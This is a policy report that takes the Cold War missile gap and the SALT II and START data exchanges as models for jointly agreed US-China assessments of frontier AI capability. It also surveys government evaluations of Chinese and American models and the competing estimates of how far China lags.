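# Arms-control data exchanges as models for jointly agreed AI capability assessments

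## What is a jointly agreed AI capability assessment, and what problem would it address?

A jointly agreed AI capability assessment is a test of what an AI model can do, run under a method, conditions and reporting rules that rival states, above all the United States and China, have agreed on beforehand. It would cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The idea borrows from arms control. During and after the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) regularly told each other what weapons they had, and each checked the other's figures with satellites and inspectors. A joint assessment would similarly let each side learn roughly how good the other's AI models are without learning how to make them.

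A jointly agreed AI capability assessment would address misperception, a state's wrong belief about what a rival can do or means to do. Such beliefs can be harmful. One case is known in unusual detail because the CIA has released about 200 documents on it.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November a US National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, said the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap". There was very little evidence for the figure of 500. In a chapter reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA collection on the episode, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces it to an earlier forecast of 500 Soviet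 long-range bombers. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force Intelligence used the same figure for ICBMs.

By February 1960 the agencies had come down somewhat. Their new estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, projected 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The Soviet Union turned out to have four. Two CIA analysts, in an essay in Bird and Bird's collection, later set the forecasts beside the real numbers of launchers:

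| Date | Actual | Air Force forecast | Agencies' joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Soviet secrecy was one reason American estimates of Soviet missile numbers were too high. Foreigners could not enter most of the country, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no source inside the missile programme. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exploited this secrecy by announcing that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. Rivalry between the American armed services made the estimates worse. In the estimate of August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, forecast 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force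 for money, forecast 200, but even that was too high.

Satellite photographs did the most to settle the matter. American U-2 spy planes had covered only part of the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower suspended their flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, and ended them permanently after Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. Three months later, a Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. Analysts still needed coverage of every plausible site, because an empty picture of one region left open the possibility that the missiles were in another. In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate of the existing force to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then they had better coverage and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British. Bird and Bird conclude that the real gap favoured the United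 States by 1961, and probably as early as 1959.

The consequences of the error are harder to establish. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the strategic trend as a candidate. Within weeks of taking office in January 1961, he ordered a speed-up of the entire missile programme. The U.S. Naval Institute's *First Hundred Days New Frontier* (1961) records that the submarine-launched Polaris missile was to arrive nine to ten months early. By May the administration had added three squadrons of 50 Minuteman ICBMs and spare production capacity. But it had also dropped two planned squadrons of Titan missiles and put off a mobile version of Minuteman, according to testimony in *Missile Hearings 16 MAY 1961* (1961), so part of the change was a swap. Alarm after Sputnik had already led the United States to station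 105 medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* counts that deployment among the causes of the 1962 crisis.

In a secretly recorded conversation reproduced in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told the president that the missile gap was "a myth in the country that did great harm". The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues more cautiously that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, since Soviet successes in rocketry had shocked everyone, including the estimators. The CIA had its own reputation to protect, but it has a point. The Minuteman and Polaris programmes were both under way before the scare, and nobody can say how many of the eventual missiles were built because of the mistaken estimates.

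Planning for the worst case can turn a wrong estimate of a rival's forces into real weapons. McNamara, in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), explained that American planners had to be conservative about both a rival's capabilities and its intentions, and to prepare for "a worst plausible case". The less planners know, the worse that case becomes, so ignorance is harmful even when nobody believes the highest estimate.

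### Why rivals misjudge each other

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained why governments often can't avoid such mistakes by asking each other. Since fighting is costly for both sides, there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to war. Fearon wanted to know what stops rational leaders from finding it.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses of *a* to the first state and *b* to the second. War is then worth *p* − *a* to the first state and 1 − *p* − *b* to the second, so both do better with any settlement that gives the first a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. For example, if *p* is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1, both prefer any share between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. But if the second state wrongly believes that *p* is 0.3,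 it will concede at most 0.4. The first will accept no less than 0.5, so they cannot reach a settlement.

The first state could correct its rival's belief by talking, so poor information alone does not explain the failure. Fearon argues that leaders have private information about their forces and their willingness to fight, and incentives to misrepresent it to get a better deal. A weak state will claim to be strong, as Khrushchev did, and so will a strong one, so a rival learns little from the claim. A state may also hide its strength if showing it would help the rival prepare. The same incentives exist in AI. The think tank CSIS, in *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, warns that governments may conceal military AI systems that perform badly to protect their reputation, or refuse to take part in exchanges to avoid disclosing what they have.

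A state with weak AI capabilities can claim strong ones as easily as a state that has them. A test that both sides have agreed on is a way around this problem, because a weak state would find it harder to demonstrate a capability it lacks in front of a rival's observers.

Testing cannot resolve Fearon's other main mechanism, the commitment problem, in which both sides may know the facts and still fail to settle because at least one would have an incentive to break the bargain later. A state that fears its rival will soon be overwhelmingly strong, and will then ignore its promises, would not be reassured by a precise measurement of the rival's progress. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's two mechanisms to rivalry over superhuman AI, judges the commitment problem the more serious of the two. If that is right, joint assessment addresses the less serious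 cause of conflict.

### Which errors a test could correct

A state can overestimate its rival, underestimate it, or misread its intentions. Tests are most useful for correcting underestimates. Kaplan gives an example from the early Cold War, when Keith Brewer of US Naval Intelligence refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb because he could not imagine another country having the skill. A doubter who watches an AI model complete a difficult task under agreed conditions has to accept that the model can do it.

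Overrating a model, the error of the missile gap, is harder to correct. When a model fails a task, a suspicious observer can always reply that it would have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more computing time, or that its owner held it back. The Corona analysts solved the same problem by photographing nearly everything, but no one can test a general-purpose model on nearly every task. Repeated failures under good conditions should still lower an inflated estimate, though how far is a matter of judgement.

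Counting launchers could not have settled the dispute over Soviet intentions. Most of the agencies behind the February 1960 estimate thought that the Soviets wanted enough missiles for deterrence and a pre-emptive strike, but the Air Force's intelligence chief held that their long-range aim was "decisive military superiority". The estimate's critical feature, according to its foreword, was a judgement about Soviet goals, which the analysts based partly on calculations of how many missiles various strategic purposes would require. A belief about what the Soviets wanted therefore helped to produce the figure for what they would have. A measured figure would at least have been independent of that belief, which would then have had to rest on other evidence.

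### The terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from arms control. A data exchange is an agreed, repeated transfer of specified information between states, about military forces or, by analogy, about AI models. Its core is the declaration, a state's own statement of what it has, in an agreed format and as of an agreed date. Between full declarations, states send notifications, short messages that report a change or an event such as a missile launch. National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other remote collection a state uses to check a rival's declarations without the rival's help. The U-2 and Corona were early examples, although in 1961 the United States had no Soviet declaration to check.

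Data exchanges, hotlines and visits to military exercises are all confidence-building measures. Such measures are often voluntary, and they make a state's forces or conduct easier for others to understand.

Other terms come from AI. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do on a defined set of tasks, for example by scoring its answers to exam questions or its attempts to find security flaws in software. In red teaming, testers use the model as someone with bad intentions would, looking for dangerous abilities and weaknesses that may not have been identified in advance. A safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models. The United States and Britain both had one by early 2024 and have since renamed them. A neutral tester belongs to neither rival and is accepted by both.

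### Test results as a data exchange

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) proposed that states share the results of red teaming and evaluations as they once shared data about weapons. Their article, *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, appeared on the national-security site Lawfare. Sarah Shoker and Alan Hickey worked on geopolitics at the AI developer OpenAI, while Andrew Reddie and Leah Walker were at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university research group.

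Their first reason is close to Fearon's. States are unlikely to accept new rules of conduct without a scientific baseline, and without tests they could bluff by overstating or understating their AI's capabilities. Shared results might also settle arguments about the risks, either by confirming them or by showing that they were exaggerated. Disclosure could also help in a crisis. If a state has already told others about a flaw in its system, and the flaw later causes an incident, they are more likely to believe its explanation that the system malfunctioned.

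For rival powers, the most important argument for joint assessments is that they may expose fewer secrets. Even allies hesitate to share information that might reveal how a military system is built. Red teaming and evaluations examine a model's behavior in use, which is less likely to give away the methods behind it. Shoker and colleagues point to a public event at the 2023 DefCon hacker conference, where attendees probed several companies' frontier models without seeing inside them. They suggest that governments could do something similar in private, through joint exercises in which each side observes the model directly. Given enough trust, the parties might later exchange questionnaires about data sets and the prompts their red teams had used.

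They note that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that an exchange can continue after relations break down. This is encouraging, but launch notifications take little effort to send, and both sides badly want them because a test launch mistaken for an attack could be catastrophic. Nothing in AI yet serves such an obvious shared interest.

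The paper cautions that tests offer "only a partial view of a model's capabilities". Frontier models are so large that human testers cannot question them for long enough to uncover everything they can do. A shared result would therefore be a report of what testers found under certain conditions, whereas a declaration of missiles is meant to be a complete list.

The proposal by Shoker and colleagues has other difficulties. They had military AI in mind, and suggested starting among the states that had signed a US-sponsored declaration on its responsible use. China had responded to that declaration with an initiative of its own, so the first exchanges would have left out the rival that the United States most needs to understand. They also say that states will join only if they already see the risks in the same way, while expecting shared results to help create that common view. This is a bit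 circular, though starting with a small exchange on a topic where the two sides already agree might get around the problem. They acknowledge, too, that knowing a state has a general-purpose technology does not reveal what it plans to do with it, since the same model can summarise reports or help to select targets. A rival would therefore learn less about intentions from an AI test than from a count of ICBMs, which have few uses.

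CSIS recommends something similar, internationally accepted benchmarks for military AI, but these would test whether a system works as expected, for instance whether AI used in nuclear early warning contains safeguards against an accidental launch. A state could score well on such a benchmark without its rivals learning how advanced its best models are. Measuring the capability gap, the difference between what two states' best models can do, requires tests of capability as well as reliability.

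### Agreeing on facts without agreeing on limits

Joint assessment does not require either side to build less. Shoker and colleagues distinguish additive confidence-building measures, in which states take on a new practice, from restrictive ones, in which they give something up. Joint assessment is additive, like missile-launch notification, in which states tell each other about launches without limiting how many missiles anyone may own. A ceiling on AI capabilities, however, would need some agreed way of measuring them, or neither side could tell whether the other was keeping to it.

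This makes joint assessment easier to accept than a limit, since no government has to stop or delay a model to take part. It also means that no government has to act on an accurate result. US intelligence had corrected its count of Soviet missiles by September 1961. Six years later, McNamara gave a speech in which he listed American forces of 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 more launchers on submarines, and said that the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States in a first strike and had no prospect of becoming able to. He added that whether the Soviets were even trying was "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would maintain its forces, and strengthen them where necessary, either way.

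## What do the United States and China already know about each other's models?

In 1961 American intelligence used satellites to count Soviet missiles. Today the US government can evaluate most leading Chinese AI models by downloading them. Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The strongest American models are closed, which means users can send requests to the company's computers and receive answers, but never get the weights. The United States therefore knows a good deal about Chinese models once they are released, and China knows rather less about American ones. A joint assessment is useful only to the extent that it adds to what the two countries already know.

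### American tests of Chinese models

The American safety institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre appears as CAISSI in NIST's newest notices. In September 2025 it published its first evaluation of Chinese models, reporting that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In November it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind American models. It published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026, and NIST's publication list also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which was released in August.

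CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) has the fullest set of scores. Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. These are some of the scores, in per cent, with American models on the right:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
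|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
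| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All five models score above 90 on the science and mathematics questions, so those tests barely distinguish them. The gap appears in practical software work, especially in hacking and on PortBench, a test that CAISI built and keeps private.

To turn scores like these into a lag, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from exam research. It gives every model *i* an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

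p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties from all the results together, then scales ability so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half. The lag is how much earlier an American model of similar ability was released. DeepSeek V4 Pro was similar to GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, but in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

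First impressions of a model can differ widely from official test results, as they did for Kimi K3. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026, and it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which produces the part of a website that users see. The next day Axios ran *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of the model's hacking skills. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target on any of 41 browser flaws, while the best models did so on 20 on average. In an attack on a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models.

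In an interview with the think tank CFR, Chris McGuire interpreted the joint test as showing that Kimi K3 was about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. His interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence is thin because the two institutes could run only a selection of their tests and based their overall cyber score on one benchmark. They also tested only hacking, so Kimi K3 may well have been level with American models at building web pages while being six months behind at breaking into networks.

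### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese organisations test American models too. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, have both tested American and Chinese models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report of July 2025 sorted models into green, yellow and red zones and put none in the red. Tests like these rate risk and rank countries at most as a by-product.

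Chinese companies make more direct comparisons. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so they probably favour its model, but Fable 5 still matched or beat K3 on the other 23.

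Chinese developers may also know the American models from heavy use. Axios noted that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and others of training their models on millions of exchanges with American ones. If the accusation is true, these developers have a very good idea of how the public versions behave.

However, the public versions can hide much of what American models can do, because American companies surround them with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI tested the American models with those outer safeguards switched off. A Chinese tester who asks the public version to write an exploit may get a refusal, which gives little indication of whether the model could have written it. China is therefore more likely to underestimate American models in hacking, where the gap seems to be large.

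### Why estimates of the gap differ

Several other bodies have tried to measure the capability gap. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, and AISI compared the hacking skills of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 14 April 2026 that American AI was three to six months ahead, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).

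| Source | What it compares | Chinese or open-model lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests, as CAISI reads them | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | about 2 months |
| Bessent | American and Chinese AI in general | 3–6 months |
| Epoch AI | best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking only | 4–7 months |
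| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI | best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | about 8 months |

The lowest and highest figures describe the same model. DeepSeek reported results on benchmarks it had selected, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two whose questions were unlikely to have leaked into training data, so CAISI's figure is better evidence of general ability. But CAISI belongs to the US government, and nobody in Beijing can inspect PortBench. CAISI's independence is disputed even in Washington. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had lost a new head after four days and had stopped publishing findings on censorship in Chinese models.

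Results also depend on the type of task. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short hacking tasks, and one almost seven months older on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Such effort can affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had recommended.

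Months are a crude measure of the gap. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American score was last no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. The best American score was about 150 until Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November 2025, so by this method the gap was five months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored three points lower, which is within Epoch's margin of error, it would have trailed GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the gap would have been more than eight months.

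Some well-known comparisons measure the gap in points or percentages rather than months. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Open Source For You's *Kimi K2.6 Pushes Open-Weights AI To Within Three Points Of Frontier Models*. By July, Kimi K3 had reached 57, just behind the two leading American models, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The Chinese business outlet Caixin Global (2026) described the same result as near parity.

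A small difference in score can take months to make up. Epoch AI estimates that the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 is 8 points. OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by about that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

Bessent gave no method in the remarks that Bloomberg quoted. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, had given the same range eleven months earlier. Two days after Bessent spoke, the analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind, and within three weeks CAISI had published its figure of eight months. People who quote a gap often have an interest in how large it appears. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as "not far behind" in an essay that defends export controls on chips, and a close rival makes such controls look more urgent.

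### What outside testing misses

Nearly all of these figures describe models that a company has released. One exception is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to only a few organisations but CAISI was able to test. It scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, well above the public American models in CAISI's table. CAISI published the score, but China could not check it. In effect, the United States had issued an unverified declaration about one of its best models. Chinese officials have to decide whether to believe it, which is the problem Fearon described.

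Legal restrictions can make a model even harder for the other country to test. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, for all users worldwide. About two weeks later, the department allowed access to Mythos 5 again for roughly 100 vetted American organisations, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. A Chinese institute cannot lawfully test a model released on those terms.

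Neither country's public tests cover the models that the other's companies use only internally. These models may matter most to the race, because a laboratory can use them to help build their successors. They also make release dates an unreliable measure of how far one country lags behind the other. The American lead is larger than it appears if American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, and smaller if Chinese companies wait longer.

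The public record also lacks information about military versions of these models. Chan testified that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both attack and defence, but CAISI's published evaluations cover commercial models. An army could give such a model secret data, extra training and its own tools, and the original model's score would then be a poor guide to what the military version can do.

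### The advantage of downloadable weights

An American tester can load Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* with a few lines of code from its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The tester can then run the model as often as they like, retrain it and keep the test questions secret. A Chinese tester of a closed American model depends on the company that runs it, and AISI notes that such companies can monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model. American open models are no substitute for the closed ones. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a score of 141, against 150 for GPT-5, the closed model OpenAI released two days later.

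Open weights also let third countries check the models themselves. In October 2026, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」*, 2026).

The American advantage lasts only as long as Chinese companies keep releasing the weights of their best models, and there are signs that this is changing. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own interface. In August 2026 Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of security work and reserved its most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. The Kimi K3 test gives some idea of what the United States would lose. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model before Moonshot had released the weights, and they attributed the narrow range of their tests to the way it was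 hosted.

### What a joint assessment could add

The United States can test Chinese models with public weights on its own, so a joint assessment would add little beyond showing how well they perform when their own developers set them up. China would learn more, especially about what American models can do without their safeguards. The United States would therefore give up more than it got unless China also submitted unreleased models.

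Both sides would benefit from a score that neither could dismiss as the other's propaganda. If they agreed on a set of tasks, "two months" and "eight months" could no longer both be defensible descriptions of the same model. The size of each side's internal lead, and which models its armed forces have, would remain uncertain unless the two governments agreed to submit those models too, and even then one might withhold its best.

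## How did the START data exchanges work?

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed on figures for each other's long-range nuclear forces in June 1979, when Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna. An accompanying memorandum gave ten figures for each country as of 1 November 1978, four of them zero. On the day of signing, each side also declared its current figures. These were the main ones:

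| | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | USSR, Nov 1978 | USSR, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| of these, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| Missile launchers on submarines | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| of these, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |

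The memorandum contained no locations or technical details. It was a small step for the Americans, since McNamara had already made their submarine figure public in 1967, but a bigger one for the Soviets. In Savranskaya and Welch's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (1994), the transcript of a conference of former officials, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, explained why. He said that in all the years of talks, Soviet diplomats had never volunteered a figure for their own nuclear arms and had even used American names for them. They waited for the Americans to offer a figure, then accepted, rejected or adjusted it.

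Dobrynin was exaggerating a little, because the Soviet Union did eventually declare its own figures, but his explanation for its reluctance is convincing. The General Staff discussed nuclear doctrine and the Foreign Ministry did not, so the diplomats knew little about how powerful their own country's missiles were and couldn't offer data that the military kept from them. Something similar could happen in AI, where companies build the best models and diplomats may not know what those models can do.

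The negotiations were also slow. In *Ambassador Ralph Earle, II* (1998), an oral history from the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, the last chief US negotiator of SALT II recalls more than six years of formal meetings at which the two sides read prepared statements to each other. Earle once told his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, that the United States accepted the Soviet wording of a paragraph. Semenov found the right page in his notes and read out the arguments for accepting it anyway. Earle thought both sides wanted a fair treaty, but neither trusted the other, so each picked apart every proposal.

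The two sides had promised to update their figures when SALT II entered into force, but it never did because the US Senate didn't approve it.

### The START memorandum

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, had a far larger data base. Its Memorandum of Understanding had four sections of totals and ten annexes of detail:

| Part | Contents |
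|---|---|
| Section I | Warheads and lifting capacity attributed to each missile type, and warheads attributed to bombers |
| Section II | Totals of the weapons that the treaty limited |
| Section III | Missiles counted with fewer warheads than before |
| Section IV | Other totals, such as test launchers |
| Annexes A–C | ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers, base by base |
| Annex D | Missiles at space launch sites |
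| Annex E | Facilities that had been eliminated |
| Annexes F–H | Technical data on missiles, bombers and nuclear cruise missiles |
| Annex I | Other lists, such as museum pieces, inspectors' entry points and each side's names for the same weapons |
| Annex J | Rules for coordinates, site diagrams, photographs and measurements |

The figures described both forces as of 1 September 1990. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, negotiators picked that date late in 1990 to give each side time to study the other's data before signing. By the time they signed, some of the data was out of date. The memorandum still listed twelve launchers on an old Soviet submarine that no longer existed. It also listed 37 Soviet fixed test launchers when the treaty allowed 25, so the Soviet Union had to destroy twelve before the treaty took effect.

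The format distinguished between different kinds of missing figures. "NONE" meant a country had no such item, a dash meant the category did not apply to it, and a blank meant the country would supply the figure once one existed. But the drafters swapped the American names of two Soviet aircraft, and the US government had to tell Moscow about the error.

START entered into force in December 1994, with Russia taking the Soviet Union's place. Each side had to update all its figures within 30 days, and then every six months. Between updates, it had five days to report any change. By 1 February each year it also had to say how many weapons of each type it planned to have deployed at the end of that year. The plan was not binding, but a government that expected to exceed it had to give 30 days' notice. These plans were the closest the exchange came to addressing the question of intentions, which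 had divided the American agencies in 1960.

### Listed figures and agreed figures

In the SALT II memorandum, the two governments had agreed that the listed weapons existed. START's negotiators decided instead that including a figure in the memorandum did not mean the other side accepted it, unless they specifically noted otherwise in the text. Either government could therefore challenge a figure later. This made the exchange easier to start, because neither side had to verify every entry before signing.

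Warheads needed another approach. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but can't see how many warheads are on the missile inside. The negotiators therefore agreed on a number of warheads for each existing type of missile. The number of missile warheads that counted under the treaty was

W = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …

where n₁ is the declared number of deployed missiles of the first type and w₁ is the agreed number of warheads for that type. The Soviet SS-N-18, a submarine-launched missile, counted as three warheads, down from seven. A hundred of them would have counted as 300 warheads, whatever was actually on board. The United States could dispute whether there were really a hundred missiles, but not that each counted as three.

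Both sides could apply this convention from outside, but it did not measure how many warheads either side had. For missiles, it gave an upper limit, provided that nobody broke the rules. For bombers, the count could be too low, because up to 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles each counted as a fixed number of warheads, which could be smaller than the number of missiles the bomber was equipped to carry.

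A state could lower the number of warheads attributed to a missile type by removing warheads, but only under restrictions. All ICBMs of one type at the same base had to have the same attributed number, so the reduction took effect only once every missile of that type at the base had been changed. Without this rule, inspectors would have had to know which missiles at a base carried fewer warheads.

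### Following one missile

Mobile missiles were the hardest to track, because a truck can carry one out of its base and hide it. START therefore required every ICBM built for mobile launchers to have a unique identifier, similar to a serial number. The *Protocol on Notifications* set out what the missile's owner had to report. A new Russian missile would have gone through roughly these stages.

The missile travels from the factory to a storage site or base. Within 48 hours of its arrival, Russia reports the missile's origin, its current location, the dates, the means of transport and the identifier. If the arrival or a later deployment changes a figure in the memorandum, Russia reports the change within five days, unless another notification has already covered it. The missile then appears in the next six-monthly update among those at its base.

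Suppose Russia then moves the missile and its launcher to another base. It must notify the United States of the move and the destination at least 24 hours before departure. Within 48 hours of arrival, it must send a second notification with the identifier. If any of the journey was by road outside the missile's normal deployment area, this notification also lists the missile's locations during that part, at intervals of no more than four days, so the United States learns the route only after the journey ends.

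American inspectors could then visit the base and compare what they found with the declaration. START allowed each side up to 15 such data update inspections a year. The United States could also ask Russia to display road-mobile launchers in the open, where satellites could count them. Before the treaty took effect, each side was to exhibit its weapons so that the other could measure them and check the technical data.

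The declarations and notifications also had to be consistent with each other. If a country declared 36 missiles at a base in January, then reported four arrivals and one departure over the next six months, its July update had to show 39. To hide a missile, a government would have had to leave it out of every document, keep it away from inspectors and make sure no satellite photographed it in the wrong place.

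The two sides sent each other notifications through their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, in the State Department in Washington and the defence ministry in Moscow. The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness* counts 152 types of notification under START. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, they were meant to help each side understand what its satellites and other national technical means detected, and prepare inspections. One undeclared missile found by a satellite or an inspector was enough to prove a declaration wrong. Finding none became better evidence that the declaration was right as photographs and inspections accumulated, but did not prove it.

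A state that dispersed its forces in a real crisis could suspend inspections and most notifications until the dispersal ended. It still had to make certain reports, including those required by a separate agreement on missile launches, and it had to send updated data once the dispersal was over. This exception was hard to avoid, since no government would report its missiles' positions when it feared an attack, but it meant that the exchange could stop when misperception was most dangerous.

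### What stayed secret

The negotiators protected some secrets by choosing where to list a weapon. The memorandum listed a missile submarine at its home base even while it was being overhauled in a shipyard. Listing the shipyard would have brought it under the treaty, and inspectors might have seen sensitive equipment there that the navy could not adequately cover. The Soviet Union still got a correct count of American submarines. The US government considered the arrangement safe because its satellites could generally keep track of submarines.

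The exchanges were also limited in precision and timing. The memorandum gave coordinates only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, a distance of nearly two kilometres north to south. If two nearby sites looked the same, the other side could ask for help telling them apart, and the owner had to answer within 15 days. When mobile missiles left their bases for an exercise, the owner had up to 18 hours after the start to report it, and had to give the bases and the time but not where the missiles had gone. The owner had to name a base visited by a bomber only if the visit lasted more than 24 hours.

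The two governments also kept much of the data from everyone else. Rules that the treaty's joint commission adopted in 1994, which appear in the State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002), sorted the notifications into three groups:

- Neither side could ever publish the other's notifications of missile identifiers, accidental losses or flight tests.
- Either side could publish the six-monthly data, and most other notifications, after three months.
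- Notifications of mobile missile movements and bomber exercises also became publishable after three months, but the government that had supplied them could block release for as long as it liked.

Geographic coordinates and the names and passport numbers of individuals stayed secret in every group.

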